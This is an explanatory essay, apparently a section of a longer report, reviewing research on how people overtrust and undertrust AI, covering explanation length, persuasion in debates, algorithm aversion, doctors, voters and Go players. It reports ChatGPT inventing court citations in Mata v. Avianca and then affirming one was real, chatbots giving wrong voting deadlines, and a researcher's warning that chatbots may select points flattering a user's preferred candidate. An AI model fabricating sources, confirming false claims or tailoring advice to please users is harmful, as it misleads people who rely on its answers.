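The reversal is small. At 99%, α is 99, so nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, and the score is roughly how much people would doubt those answers on average. They would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. The trained program predicted these beliefs, which were not collected from people using GPT-4 or Alpaca. It may matter more that, for all eight models, people would think a wrong answer more likely right than wrong.

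Experts misjudge the limits of AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

### Long explanations and persuasive arguments

An explanation should help people decide whether to believe an answer. But a chatbot's explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer, and most users can only judge how the explanation sounds.

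*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which was the probability it gave to its answer. They measured how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 75% to 78% for the models' confidence and 59% to 60% for the people's estimates. The models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

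Next, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, others about 25 or 35, and the shortest gave only the answer and how confident the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People picked out the right answer about equally often with the longest explanations (54%) and the shortest (57%).

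People were also too confident in the models overall, though the choice of questions may account for some of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who has found chatbots more reliable than that in daily life would reasonably overestimate them here. The choice of questions doesn't affect the finding about length.

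Training may partly explain the confident tone. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that human raters prefer long, detailed explanations, so reinforcement learning from human feedback makes such explanations more common. A model may also continue with whatever text best fits the answer it has already given, which will usually be a defence of that answer.

Arguments can also change opinions on subjects that people know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 judgments of how plausible common-sense statements were. Arguments written by language models raised the ratings when they favoured a statement and lowered them when they opposed it. People who use AI may misjudge themselves as well as the system. About 500 people worked on reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*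 reports that using AI led people to overestimate how well they had done.

#### Winning a debate without following it

de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, ask whether a system has to understand a debate in order to persuade people in it. The 2025 preprint of the paper describes 51 debates, on subjects from cats and dogs to legalising cannabis. In ten of them a person debated ChatGPT. In 28 a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which had a set of formal rules about when to question, challenge or concede. In the other 13, two models debated each other.

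About three of the 28 people (11%) who debated GPT-4 Turbo with the rules reported changing their minds. The figure for ChatGPT was 3%, which is hard to interpret because 3% of ten debates is less than one person.

The researchers then turned the transcripts into audio with similar voices for both sides and played them to 15 listeners. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. The figure was 34% to 35% for the five who knew that at least one speaker might be an AI and the five who knew which speakers were AIs. With groups this small, one easily persuaded listener could have changed the result considerably.

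To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators mark the arguments in every debate, judging, for instance, whether a speaker had given reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and how strong the argument was. Four language models did the same task. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 80% of arguments deserve the same label, a program that always gives that label agrees with people 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question.

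The models also judged inconsistently. Human annotators chose the speaker they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time, while the models did so 55% of the time on average. The annotators called 24% of debates a draw, and no model did so for more than 4%.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that successful argument doesn't require understanding, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. GPT-4 Turbo did the persuading, and to prevent models from favouring their own text, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did the marking. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 Turbo could follow the debates it had won. On an ability-based account, understanding a debate also takes abilities other than marking arguments, such as answering an opponent's point. The results do show that a persuasive performance is poor evidence that a system can evaluate arguments, though all five models are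 now old.

### Rejecting a good adviser

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, summarise this "algorithm aversion" as penalising a tool more harshly than a human adviser for the same mistake. But in other experiments, people favoured an algorithm over human judgment.

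Human projection, or judging AI as if it were a person, may explain how the same people can trust AI both too much and too little. A person who fails an easy problem probably can't do harder ones, so an AI's mistake on an easy problem looks like strong evidence of incompetence. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier computer vision research in which people underestimated detectors that had missed something in an easy-looking image. The onlookers who thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake judged it in a similar way, since a human who played that move probably would have been wrong.

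Dreyfuss and Raux tested this outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. Most of its answers were very useful, but it sometimes misunderstood a question. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its real failures. One group saw mistakes that a person might have made, and the other saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would have given. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Neither advice about where in the car to install the seat nor advice about brands of baby food would help, but only the baby food answer is bizarre.

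Trust fell 75% more after the bizarre answers than after the reasonable mistakes. When participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the bizarre answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. The bizarre answers were no worse for a parent who needed help, and they weren't a sign that Dewey was wrong more often.

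Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but didn't find it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it worked. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complicated ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

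Someone who doesn't mind risk should bid up to $0.45 (0.9 × $0.50) for a tool they think has a 90% chance of working, and up to $0.25 if they think the chance is 50%. The participants bid far too little for a tool that had failed once in ten tries, then reduced their bids by only six cents when it failed five times. This looks more like general caution than a severe reaction to errors, though the participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill.

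Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. People use calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams was as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complicated ones. A parent who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food had no such pattern to learn.

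#### "It only predicts words"

Some people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 with over 1,400 people online and 56,000 in field studies. Consumers discounted algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed subjective or uniquely human, even though algorithms often did better than people at those tasks.

The complaint that a chatbot only predicts words is an argument of this kind. Even if the description is accurate, people can't infer from it how often the chatbot's answers are right. Someone who ignores correct advice for this reason makes the same mistake as someone who accepts wrong advice because it is fluent, since neither has checked the system's record on similar questions. The complaint may not influence people much, however. Stone gave some participants a news story that described language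 models in computational terms and others a story that described them in human terms, and this made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to ChatGPT.

#### Doctors and AI predictions

Specialist knowledge doesn't prevent undertrust. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), whose work Dreyfuss and Raux describe, gave radiologists high-quality AI predictions, but the radiologists' diagnoses became no more accurate because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. They could have done this by ignoring correct predictions or following incorrect ones, and the unchanged average accuracy doesn't show how often each happened.

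The Swedish breast-screening trial had a better outcome, perhaps because the AI system's risk score was also used to choose which X-rays got a second reader. High-risk images got the extra attention whether or not anyone believed the score. The trial wasn't designed to test this explanation.

### Lawyers, voters and Go players

In 2023, a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Looking the cases up would have taken minutes, but he instead asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Projecting human habits onto the chatbot helps explain the error. A human assistant who supplies case names, courts and quotations has almost certainly read something, because inventing them would take effort and could end a career. A language model produces a false citation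 as easily as a true one.

Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions from real voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When a user asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results from the website.

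An earlier test by the company Forum AI covered a wider range of questions and found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

These tests measured how much wrong advice the chatbots gave, not how much of it voters accepted. A voter who checked the deadline with the election office would not have been harmed. But a wrong deadline looks just like a right one, so nothing about it would prompt a voter to check.

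People can also trust a chatbot's political advice too much when each fact in it is correct. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on people at Johns Hopkins University, warns that a chatbot may select points that favour the candidate a user already prefers, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Campaigns are also writing material for chatbots to find and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, says an answer about a candidate may just reflect who worked hardest to influence it.

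Go professionals rely on AI under much better conditions. Since 2016 they have studied their games with engines that are stronger than any human and can grade every move. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before.

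Many of these players can't explain the engine moves they copy, and they usually don't need to, because the engine is right far more often than they are. But an engine rates a move highly because of the continuation it has calculated, so a player who has memorised only the move may follow it with a mistake. Copying also fails where the engine itself is wrong. KataGo, for example, misjudges large rings of stones, though a professional who looked at such a ring would probably notice the danger.

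### Remedies that researchers have tested

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove human-like features | Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people | Those who gave the AI every task fell from 34% to 15% |
| Match the wording to the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people | Better judgment of which answers were right, but no more correct answers |
| Tell listeners that a speaker is an AI | de Wynter and Yuan, 15 listeners | Reported changes of position fell from 62% to about 34% |
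| Describe language models in computational terms | Stone, 529 people | No effect on the mental capacities people attributed |

In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, the human-like AI had a name, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Other participants saw the same system presented as a neutral "black box", which made them warier and also improved their choices. The best choice was to leave the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to the human. In the black-box group, 73% chose this, compared with 55% in the human-like group. The groups had only 58 and 59 members, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the human-like features, since people enjoy them.

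Adding human features can have the opposite effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities. Stone's news story had no such effect, so the medium or the particular description may matter.

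Telling listeners about AI involvement made them more critical of everything the AI argued, including its good points. This protects people from manipulation but may also lead them to reject sound arguments. An experiment that counted how many good and bad arguments people accepted could show whether disclosure reduces overtrust without increasing undertrust.

The most promising remedy may be to have a model say how sure it is. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people understood "I'm not sure" and "I'm somewhat sure" as intended and adjusted their confidence. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its real confidence, by counting only the responses where the two happened to match. People became better at judging which answers were right, but the answers they gave did not improve.

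This result was disappointing because most participants knew little about the subjects and had only the model's explanation and their own knowledge to work from. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have no better source. A voter has one, so reading "I'm not sure about this deadline" could prompt a call to the election office.
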